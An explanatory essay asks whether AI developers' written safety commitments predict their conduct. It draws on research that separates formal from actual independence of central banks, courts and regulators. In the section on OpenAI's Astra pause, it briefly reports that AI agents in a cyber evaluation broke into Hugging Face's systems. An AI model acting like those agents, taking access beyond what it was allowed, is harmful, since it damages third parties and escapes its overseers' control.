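# Do written AI safety commitments predict what developers actually do?

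## What AI developers have promised, and what it would mean to keep the promise

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer of what it will or will not do for safety. Since 2023, most of the leading developers have made such commitments in writing, some as pledges to governments and some as company policies. Most are voluntary, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Outsiders read the commitments partly as forecasts of how a developer will train, test, release and use its models. Researchers in other fields face similar questions about how well written rules predict behavior. Political scientists, for example, score a central bank's independence in law separately from its independence in practice.

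### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise them, the signatories undertook to:

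1. red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with both staff and outsiders taking part;
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made content;
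6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

Which models the commitments cover matters as much as what they require. The July wording covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. If a company released its most powerful model yet, but that model was still weaker than GPT-4, none of the eight commitments would have applied to it under the July wording, and all eight would have under the September wording.

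Much of the language is also vague. Under the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but there is no clear point at which a company has done that. Wang and colleagues had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators (observable facts that stand in for something harder to observe) before they could score any company.

The next large pledge came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. A company could keep the core part of the pledge by publishing a protocol, regardless of how much the protocol committed it to do.

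### Safety frameworks and system cards

The documents that companies publish under the Seoul pledge have various names, most commonly "safety framework." The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes these frameworks as setting out the tests and protections that developers intend to apply as their models grow more capable. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve.

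A full framework has four parts: thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, and a pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example. Thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Safeguards are the required protections, which must be in place before release at High and already in place during development at Critical. If the safeguards are not ready, the company pauses. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on all this, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

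Not every framework has all the parts. METR's count in December 2025 came out as follows.

| Part of the framework | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

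Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had published frameworks without conditions for halting development, so none of the four would have broken a promise by failing to pause.

Statements within one framework can also differ in force, so anyone who wants to count a developer's promises must first decide which statements qualify. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that in the first version of its policy Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to adopt alone. The policy also includes goals in a published roadmap, which Anthropic calls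 "not hard commitments", and undertakings to delay development that apply only in certain situations, for instance when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own.

Most of what outsiders know about developers' conduct comes from a different document, the system card, which some companies call a model card. A developer publishes it with a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, resistance to users who try to get round the safeguards, false statements, alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and dangerous capabilities. It also includes results from two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The developer writes the card and can revise it. After the release on 3 September, OpenAI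 (2026) logged changes to the web version on 22 and 29 September.

Developers have also promised to publish system cards and similar reports. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to publishing its findings on dangerous capabilities with each frontier release. Anthropic has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its deployed models together, whether or not it is launching a new one. Readers can check both promises against publication dates.

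### One promise to halt, read closely

Promises to pause are harder to check. OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

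The condition stopped being hypothetical in August 2026. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the break-in. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training met the new requirements, a significant number of other workloads remained paused, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI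 concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra does meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how the promise is read. On a strict reading, the duty to halt began no later than 7 August and covered all development of Astra, so any continued training was a breach unless a Critical standard already existed in writing. On a lenient reading, the duty began only when OpenAI reached its firm conclusion, by which time new requirements were in place and there was nothing left to halt. On a third reading, "halt" applies only to work that falls outside the new standard, so a selective pause was exactly what the promise required. The strict reading is closest to the plain wording, but the third best fits the rest of the framework, because OpenAI also requires safeguards during development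 at the Critical level, which makes sense only if development can continue under them.

To settle the matter, an outsider would need the dates when the evidence first pointed to Critical and when a written Critical standard existed, along with a log of what OpenAI did with Astra between them. OpenAI's posts describe stricter requirements but don't give the date when these amounted to a Critical standard. The posts are also the company's own account, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) attributed its information about the pause to OpenAI.

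### Four different questions

People who ask whether a company lives up to its policy may have any of four things in mind.

1. *Fulfilment rate:* the number of promises for which there is evidence that the company kept them, divided by the number it made.
2. *Predictive value:* how much knowing the text improves a forecast of later conduct. Let a forecaster predict some item of conduct from ordinary background knowledge, such as the company's size and record. Then let her read the commitment and predict again. The predictive value is the fall in her average error.
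3. *Constraint:* the difference between what the company did and what it would have done had it never made the commitment.
4. *Safety:* whether the conduct kept the risk of a specified harm below a stated limit. OpenAI's framework, for instance, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Calculating the fulfilment rate involves two awkward choices. The first is how to score conditional promises. A company cannot break a promise to halt at a threshold that none of its models has reached, so counting every such promise as kept raises the rate without the company doing anything. The second is how to score silence. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero when they did not find sufficient public evidence. A rate built this way measures how much a company discloses as well as whether it keeps its promises, because a company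 that keeps its word in private scores the same as one that breaks it.

Developers could keep every promise they make without those promises having any predictive value. If every developer red-teams its models, including those that never promised to, then knowing who promised doesn't improve a forecast. A policy can also predict behaviour well without constraining it, because cautious people tend to write cautious policies, and their caution may explain both the policy and the behaviour. A promise can also affect behaviour even when it is broken. For example, a company might promise to wait for its test results, then wait a month and release the model without them. If it would otherwise have released the model at once, the promise delayed the release by a month.

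Constraint is the hardest to observe, because nobody can see what the same company would have done without its commitment. In the case of Astra, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down that summer, the Hugging Face break-in and the signs of Critical capability. A break-in at another company is reason enough to stop training even without a framework, so the pause alone is weak evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, and in particular whether it changed what they did. That would help, though companies have an obvious interest in how that question is answered.

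A developer can break a safety commitment without creating much risk. After its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) listed where it had not met the policy's exact requirements, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. A company can also keep every promise and still release something dangerous that no promise covered.

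### Two invented companies

Suppose company A makes ten modest promises, such as naming a safety contact and publishing a system card within three months of each release. It keeps nine, a fulfilment rate of 90%. Company B makes ten demanding promises, such as giving outside testers four weeks with every model before release and holding back any model that fails their tests. It keeps six, a rate of 60%.

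Now suppose that one of B's precautions does as much good as three of A's. A has then taken 9 units of precaution and B has taken 18. B stays ahead as long as one of its precautions is worth more than one and a half of A's. Conduct that neither company promised could change this result. If A also takes precautions worth 10 units without mentioning them in a policy, it moves ahead, 19 to 18.

None of these numbers tells a reader about constraint. The table gives two histories, both consistent with everything above (leaving A's unmentioned precautions aside).

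| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Units of precaution taken | 9 | 18 |
| History 1: units it would have taken anyway | 9 | 15 |
| History 1: constraint | 0 | 3 |
| History 2: units it would have taken anyway | 2 | 18 |
| History 2: constraint | 7 | 0 |

In the first history, A promised only what it already did, while B took one burdensome precaution that it would have skipped without its policy. In the second, A's managers would have dropped seven of their nine modest measures without a written commitment, while B's policy only described what B already did.

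B's policy can still be informative even though B broke four of its promises. Suppose A promised none of B's ten demanding precautions and takes none of them. Across both companies, the precautions are then taken in 6 of 20 cases. A forecaster who knows this overall rate but has not read the policies gives every case a 30% chance. If we count a precaution taken as 1 and one not taken as 0, her average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who has read the policies, and knows how reliable such promises are, gives B's cases a 60% chance and A's 0%. Her error is 0.24 on B's cases and 0 on A's, or 0.12 on average. Reading the policies therefore cuts the error by about 43%, and half of that reduction comes from learning that A did not promise these precautions.

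Even so, B is not necessarily the safer company, because safety depends on which promises a company keeps as well as how many. If one of the four promises B broke was to hold back models that fail their tests, keeping the other six may do little to reduce the risk.

### Subtracting one score from another

Subtracting a company's policy score from its conduct score does not measure the gap between what it promised and what it did, because a point on one scale is not equivalent to a point on the other. Suppose companies A and B score 40 and 80 out of 100 on policy, and 50 and 70 on conduct. A appears to do 10 points more than it promised, and B 10 points less. Now suppose a second team of scorers replaces some easy conduct items with hard ones and gives A 30 and B 85 for the same conduct. A then appears to fall 10 points short of its promises and B to exceed its own by 5, even though both teams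 rank B's conduct above A's.

The companies also define the same risk labels differently. In the passages that METR collected, OpenAI uses "High" for a model that gives meaningful help to anyone with a basic relevant technical background in making a known biological or chemical threat. Microsoft uses "High" for meaningful help to someone with, for example, a science or engineering education, and "Critical" for a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The same model could therefore be "High" at OpenAI and "Critical" at Microsoft. A scorer who gives each company a point for having safeguards at "High" may be giving it for safeguards that apply at different levels of capability.

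If the scores are standardised, so that each becomes a distance from the industry average, the difference between them measures how much higher a company stands among its peers on paper than in practice. It does not measure whether the company kept its promises, because all the differences could be zero even if every company broke half of its promises.

Subtracting what a developer did from what it promised works when both numbers describe the same item in the same unit. If developer B promised outside testers 28 days and gave them 20, it fell short by eight days, which can be measured without a rubric. Combining that shortfall with another, such as publishing a system card a month late, still requires a judgement about how much each one matters.

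## How political scientists separate formal from actual independence

Governments often promise by law not to interfere with a public body, for example by stating that judges serve for life or that a minister cannot dismiss the head of the energy regulator. Political scientists call this legal protection *formal* or *de jure* independence. They call the body's freedom from political pressure in practice *actual* or *de facto* independence. They measure the two with different evidence and then check whether one predicts the other. An AI developer's written commitment corresponds to formal independence, and its conduct to actual independence.

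### Central banks

A government that controls its central bank can have it create money to cover a budget deficit, which tends to raise prices. Many countries have laws that limit this control. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored those laws in up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from the 1950s to the 1980s. They scored only the text of each bank's charter and deliberately ignored how it was applied. Their index has 16 items, each scored from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and a term of under four years scores 0. Limits on lending to the government carry half the weight, rules about the governor carry 20%, and the rest covers who sets monetary policy and whether price stability is the bank's stated goal.

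Political scientists measured actual independence mainly by counting how often each country replaced its central bank governor. A governor who expects dismissal has little reason to resist the government, and frequent vacancies let the government pick people who will comply. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

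In the 1980s, industrial and developing countries had almost the same median score for the legal independence of their central banks, 0.33 and 0.34. Yet over the four decades, no industrial country replaced its central bank governor more than once every five years on average, while more than half of the developing countries did. Across all countries, the rank correlation between the legal index and turnover was zero to three decimal places. Even the governor's legal term, the clause that bears most directly on turnover, accounted together with the decade for only about 7% of the variation.

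Cukierman and colleagues then compared both measures with inflation. A few countries had three-digit inflation that would have dominated the comparison, so they used the share of value that money loses in a year, D = π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate. Inflation of 100% gives D = 0.5.

Among industrial countries, a legal score 0.5 higher was associated with a D about 0.03 lower, which is roughly three percentage points less inflation where inflation is low. Among developing countries, inflation had no detectable relationship with the legal index but a strong one with turnover. Replacing the governor every two years instead of every five (0.5 changes a year instead of 0.2) was associated with a D about 0.08 higher (0.3 × 0.28). That difference is equivalent to inflation of about 22% instead of 11%.

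The result for industrial countries came from the limits on lending to the government. Rules about the governor, policy-making and objectives did not significantly help explain inflation, so most of the differences between two countries' legal scores could be irrelevant to it.

The same study also calculated something close to a fulfilment rate by dividing the governor's actual time in office by the legal term. This ratio predicted inflation on its own, but it was no longer statistically significant once the model included turnover.

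The turnover result looks weaker in later work. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) used new turnover data for a very large sample of countries, extending into the 1990s. With control variables, turnover often had no significant relationship with inflation. When it did, the relationship appeared only if the sample included high-inflation countries. A few countries with runaway inflation and a new central bank governor every year can produce a strong correlation that is weak evidence about the rest.

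High inflation may also cause some of the turnover, because it discredits a central bank and gives the government a reason to replace its governor. In the 1992 data, turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and inflation also predicted later turnover.

### Why an obedient governor keeps the job

A low turnover rate is hard to interpret. Let p be the chance that a governor defies the government in a given year, and q the chance that the government then removes the governor. Political removals happen at a rate of p × q, which is low if either p or q is low.

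Two governors can have the same turnover rate even though only one can defy the government and expect to stay. Suppose the first defies the government every other year, and the government removes a defiant governor one time in ten. The rate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or one removal every 20 years. The second defies a different government only one year in twenty, because that government always removes a governor who does. The rate is also 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

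Iceland had the lowest turnover of central bank governors among the industrial countries and also the highest inflation. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that governors there and in Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom stayed in office for a long time because they did what the government wanted. They therefore treated turnover as informative about independence mainly when it exceeded about 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year. Above that rate, a governor typically leaves before the next election cycle ends, which makes it hard to hold to any policy the government dislikes.

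Low inflation doesn't prove that a central bank is independent either. Japan scored only 0.18 on the legal index in the 1980s and had inflation of about 3%. Its Ministry of Finance had strong influence over the central bank but was strongly opposed to inflation, so the bank produced the result that an independent bank might have produced.

### Courts

Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, distinguish two meanings of actual judicial independence, autonomy and influence. A judge is autonomous if her rulings reflect her own view of the case and not undue pressure. She is influential if, in addition, officials carry out her rulings even when politicians would prefer that they didn't.

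Political scientists compared 13 measures of judicial independence, three of them formal and ten behavioural. The formal measures score rules such as how long judges serve and whether the constitution protects their finances. The behavioural measures draw on sources such as expert surveys, a survey of company executives and the US State Department's human rights reports. One uses the share of a country's money held outside cash, on the theory that people keep money in banks when they trust the state not to seize it.

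The behavioural measures all correlated positively with each other. The executives' survey and one of the scores based on State Department reports correlated at 0.71, although they came from quite different sources. The formal measures correlated weakly with the behavioural ones, and in some cases negatively. They did not correlate strongly with each other either, because each research team had scored a different selection of rules and countries that adopted one protection did not reliably adopt the others.

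Ríos-Figueroa and Staton argue that a rule matters through the incentives it creates, which can vary with the political setting. A secure life term frees a judge from worrying about reappointment, but it also lets a president who has filled the court with loyalists keep them there for decades. An index that awards a point for life tenure treats the two cases alike. How long judges actually serve is also an ambiguous measure, as it is for central bankers, because a government has no reason to purge judges who already defer to it.

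In a 2007 article, Hayo and Voigt concluded that formal independence was the single most important predictor of actual independence, although the relationship was small. The working-paper version, *Explaining de facto judicial independence* (Hayo and Voigt 2003), reports a correlation of 0.22 between the formal index and an index of actual independence across 80 countries. This means that a linear relationship between the two accounts for about 5% of the variation in either one. The index of actual independence covers, among other things, how long the highest judges really serve, how often governments have removed them and whether their pay has kept up with prices.

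So the two camps disagree less than it seems, because formal rules can predict actual independence better than other factors do and still predict it weakly. Formal rules are also not the best predictor in every sample. In the working paper's largest sample, which covered 46 countries, they had a smaller standardised effect than either national income or public confidence in the legal system.

Melton and Ginsburg (2014) studied provisions both individually and in combination. According to Hayo and Voigt (2018), in *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, none of the usual provisions correlated significantly with actual independence on its own. Only some combinations predicted it, according to the literature review in *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*. This is a problem for any index that simply adds up points, because one protection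 may have no effect without another. For example, a fixed term does little for a judge whom the president can dismiss at will.

The 2018 paper also follows 87 countries from 1975 to 2015, measuring actual independence with a statistical model that combines eight existing indicators. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with a rise of about 0.06 in actual independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Hayo and Voigt accounted for how closely each year's score resembles the previous year's, the figure fell below 0.01. The relationship also came entirely from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and was not significant among the 21 countries that were already members in 1972.

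This looks like the reverse of the central bank result, where the law mattered in the industrial countries. One likely reason is that courts in long-standing OECD members differ little in practice. The model puts their actual independence at around 0.9 out of 1 whatever their constitutions contain, which leaves little variation for the text to predict. The central bank study, by contrast, related the law to inflation, which does vary among rich countries.

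As with central banks, scores for formal and actual judicial independence relate differently to outcomes. Feld and Voigt reported in 2003 that actual judicial independence was associated with faster economic growth in 56 countries, while formal independence was not. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* uses newer data and again finds no systematic relationship between formal independence and growth.

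### Regulators

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied 87 agencies that regulate fields such as energy, financial markets, medicines and food safety in 17 Western European countries. They scored each agency's formal independence from its statutes, using items such as whether the head serves a fixed term, whether the head may hold another public office and who controls the budget.

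To measure actual independence, they gathered data on the tenure of 321 agency heads and combined two numbers, turnover and political vulnerability. Turnover is one divided by the average tenure in years. Political vulnerability is the percentage of changes of government that were followed within six months by a new agency head. In Greece, for example, all the board members of the financial markets regulator lost their positions after the March 2004 election.

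They then estimated how actual independence varied with formal independence, holding constant other factors such as the strength of the rule of law and the number of veto players (actors whose agreement a government needs before it can act). An agency one standard deviation higher on formal independence scored about 0.2 higher on actual independence, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. By this estimate, for the Greek financial regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to match Norway on the rule of law and give the agency one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

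With nothing held constant, the correlation between the formal and actual scores was only 0.03. A correlation this low can mask a real relationship, as an invented example shows. Suppose two agencies in a law-abiding country score 1 and 2 on paper and 6 and 7 in practice, while two agencies in a less law-abiding country score 2 and 3 on paper and 5 and 6 in practice. Within each country, an extra point on paper goes with an extra point in practice. Across all four agencies, the correlation is zero because the country with stronger statutes has less respect for law.

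A forecaster could therefore have learned almost nothing about the European agencies' actual independence from their statutes alone, but the statutes would have been of some use to one who also knew the country.

The result is somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed even the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.10).

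Their measure has the same weakness as turnover does for central banks, because they had to assume that long tenure always indicates independence and never deference. To check this, they looked at the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen had led agencies where a change of government had never been followed by a change of head, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. This makes it unlikely that many were loyal to one party, but it doesn't rule out that some gave every government what it wanted. The occasional recorded conflict is better evidence of independence. For example, Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, ran Sweden's environmental agency and successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river.

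### When law and practice coincide

Governments have reasons to write better laws than they intend to follow. Hayo and Voigt point out in their 2003 paper that a modern constitution pleases voters, foreign investors and aid donors at once. The disadvantage comes later, when a court rules against the government. The government will then obey the constitution only if breaking it would be worse for the government than complying, for instance because newspapers would report the breach or organised groups would protest.

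Some of the evidence fits this account. Among the European regulators, actual independence was higher where the rule of law was stronger and where a government needed more actors to agree before it could punish an agency. Hayo and Voigt (2024), in *Judicial Independence*, studied courts worldwide from 1950 to 2018 and found that formal independence very often exceeded actual independence. The gap was smaller in countries with more veto players, a freer press and more democracy, and larger where corruption was worse. As with company scores, comparing countries is more informative than the gap itself. But the 2003 paper found no effect from its measure of citizens' capacity for collective action, though with only 20 countries it could easily have missed one.

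The kind of rule matters too. The limits on central bank lending, which did best in the 1992 study, restrict one type of transaction between the bank and the treasury. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* argues that researchers should give up on general indexes and link one specific rule to one behaviour through a stated mechanism. Its example is how hard a constitution is to amend. If amendment is easy, a government that loses a case can change the constitution to get its way, so judges have less reason to rule against it. Courts did strike down government legislation more often in democracies whose constitutions were harder to amend. Their behaviour also varied more, as one would expect if a rigid constitution makes judges freer to rule against the government and their own views determine whether they do.

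An agency can also be more independent in practice than on paper. Hanretty and Koop note that statutes in Commonwealth countries often give ministers sweeping powers that nobody expects them to use except in an emergency. Scoring such an agency from its statute alone would understate its independence.

### How far the analogy extends to AI developers

AI developers face a similar temptation, because a safety policy can reassure customers, employees and regulators as soon as it appears, but keeping its promises may later delay a product. Company policies can also resemble the Commonwealth statutes. For example, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and how much that power matters depends on how often the leadership uses it.

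Low turnover is ambiguous at AI companies too. If the head of safety has held the post for years, the company may listen to its safety staff, or it may have found someone who never objects. The same two explanations fit a company that has never overruled its safety staff. Outsiders learn more from known disagreements between safety and product staff.

Independence is a relationship between two parties. Politicians write the law, and it protects a separate body, such as a central bank, that has its own staff and legal powers. Most safety commitments have only one party, since the company that writes the promise must also keep it. A promise to publish a system card, for example, has nothing to do with anyone's independence. The nearest equivalent to a central bank is a board committee or an outside tester with real power over a release, and measures of independence suit those bodies better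 than the company as a whole.

Companies can also amend their policies without outside consent, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its own. A government usually needs a special majority, and sometimes a referendum, to change the constitution. If the finding about rigid constitutions applies here, the people inside a company who are meant to enforce its policy have less freedom to refuse management than a constitutional court has to refuse a government, because management can change the policy when it dislikes their decision.

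There are also too few companies to use the same statistics, since METR counted only twelve published frameworks. The correlation of 0.22 between formal and actual judicial independence came from 80 countries and was still only borderline statistically significant. With twelve companies, the same correlation would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.7, so policies could be misleading or could predict conduct well. Controlling for other factors, as the regulator study did, would be nearly impossible.

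Researchers could get more cases by counting each promise or each model release separately. But releases by one company share managers and habits, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty releases by twenty companies. Hanretty and Koop had to allow for the same problem among agencies in the same country.

Outside enforcement is the most important difference, and its effect is the hardest to predict. When a developer breaks a voluntary policy, there is often no court to order it to comply. A board, a large customer or a government client might act as a veto player, but outsiders rarely know whether any of them can block a decision. The regulator study suggests that conduct will be worse on average where enforcement is weak, but the policies could still be informative. Among courts, formal rules predicted practice only in countries outside the long-standing OECD members,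 and practice varied more in those countries. AI developers may also vary a good deal, in which case even unenforced policies could help identify the more careful companies.

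## Measuring how much a written policy commits a company to

To test whether policies help identify the more careful companies, researchers first have to score each policy. Political scientists who score the independence of regulators found this harder than it looks, because a rule's wording doesn't show how strong an incentive it creates. If a law lets the government reappoint the head of a regulator, a head who wants a second term has a reason to please the government. Allowing a third term may do little more harm, because someone who has served two may be ready to retire. Yet indexes of independence typically give 1 point if the law forbids reappointment, 0.5 if it allows one and 0 if it allows more, which treats both steps as equally harmful.

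### Finding out which items belong in an index

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop surveyed regulators around the world about the laws that govern them, using questions from an existing index, and analysed the answers of 175 agencies. To check the answers, they read the statutes of 20 European competition authorities themselves. Their reading agreed fairly well with the survey, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

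They then treated formal independence as a latent trait, meaning one that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from several imperfect signs. The method comes from educational testing. Strong students get a good exam question right more often than weak students do. If they don't, the question is measuring something else. Here the agencies are the students, the legal provisions are the questions, and a provision that protects the agency counts as a right answer. A provision's discrimination is how sharply it separates agencies with more formal independence from those with less.

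Four customary items had a discrimination that was negative or close to zero, so Hanretty and Koop dropped them:

- who appoints the head of the agency;
- who appoints its board;
- how much the agency must report to the legislature;
- whether the agency has exclusive competence, meaning that it alone regulates its field.

It was surprising that the appointment items failed, since every index that Hanretty and Koop knew of included them. Those indexes gave more points for appointment by the legislature than by the government. But the government often controls the legislature, and where it doesn't, each party may put its own loyalists on the board. Exclusive competence fails because it measures how much power an agency has, and an agency with little power can still use that power freely.

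The revised index correlated at 0.34 with another researcher's ratings of actual independence for 16 Western European agencies, compared with 0.23 for the old index. With so few agencies, neither correlation was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the revised index predicts actual independence better.

Scorers must also decide how to score a law that has no rule on a topic. Cukierman and colleagues treated a central bank law with no rule on dismissal as if it forbade dismissal, while later indexes treated such a law as if it allowed dismissal. Among the 175 agencies, those whose laws didn't specify how long the head serves tended to have low formal independence. This wasn't true of agencies whose laws had no rule on dismissal, which could be more independent than agencies whose laws had a weak one. Hanretty and Koop therefore suggest treating the absence of a rule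 as missing data.

How to score a topic that an AI policy doesn't mention depends on whether the score measures what the company promised or what it does. A company whose policy doesn't mention outside testing hasn't promised any, so zero is the correct score for its promise. But zero is a poor guess at whether the company uses outside testers.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and fall into four dimensions that each make up a quarter of the total:

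- *risk identification:* how the company finds out which dangers its models could pose;
- *risk analysis and evaluation:* how much risk it will accept, and what measurements show that a model needs more protection;
- *risk treatment:* what protections it will use and how it will check that they work;
- *risk governance:* who decides, who can object and who audits.

A company gets one of seven scores on each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% for "decent information" with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than wording that leaves the company free to act or not ("we may consider").

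One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. Readers therefore can't tell from the published scores how much two people would differ if they scored the same framework independently. But the team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check any of them.

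| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
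| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score that any of the twelve had earned on each criterion, then combined these scores using the same weights. A company that copied the best provision for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

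The scores apply to OpenAI's framework of April 2025, xAI's of August 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, from May 2025. The team left out a second, less comprehensive framework that Anthropic had also published. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so its 34% score describes a policy that is no longer in force. The new version weakened the promise to pause but added the Risk Reports, so it could score higher or lower.

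SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but G42's score would be more convincing if it came from someone else.

The overall score can hide a lopsided policy. xAI scored 16% overall with a policy that describes dangers well but promises little about them. It came close to the top on identifying risks, partly because it set out five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. It came last on treating risks, with 5%.

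### Coding one clause at a time

Even on a single criterion, companies can get the same score for very different promises. One criterion is whether the company will stop development if its protections fall short. Stelling and colleagues gave both OpenAI and xAI 50%. OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical level, while xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". METR had left xAI out of its count on this point.

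A scorer can distinguish such promises by coding each clause separately, with seven fields. The first four are the *actor* who has the duty, the *trigger* that creates it, the *required action*, and the *deadline*. The other three are the *evidence* an outsider could use to check whether the action happened, the *exceptions* that excuse the actor, and *who decides* whether the duty applies and whether the company has met it.

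The table applies the scheme to two sentences from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026. The firm sentence is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." In the discretionary one, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases its specific commitments don't cover.

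| Field | Publishing Risk Reports | Considering a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trigger | The passage of time | None stated |
| Required action | Publish a report on all publicly deployed models and the riskiest new internal ones | Consider pausing |
| Deadline | Six months after the last report, with information no more than 30 days old | None |
| Evidence | The report and its date | None required |
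| Exceptions | Anthropic may black out passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but must disclose that it did | None needed, since Anthropic may decide not to pause |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy; sometimes also the board and an outside trust | Not stated |

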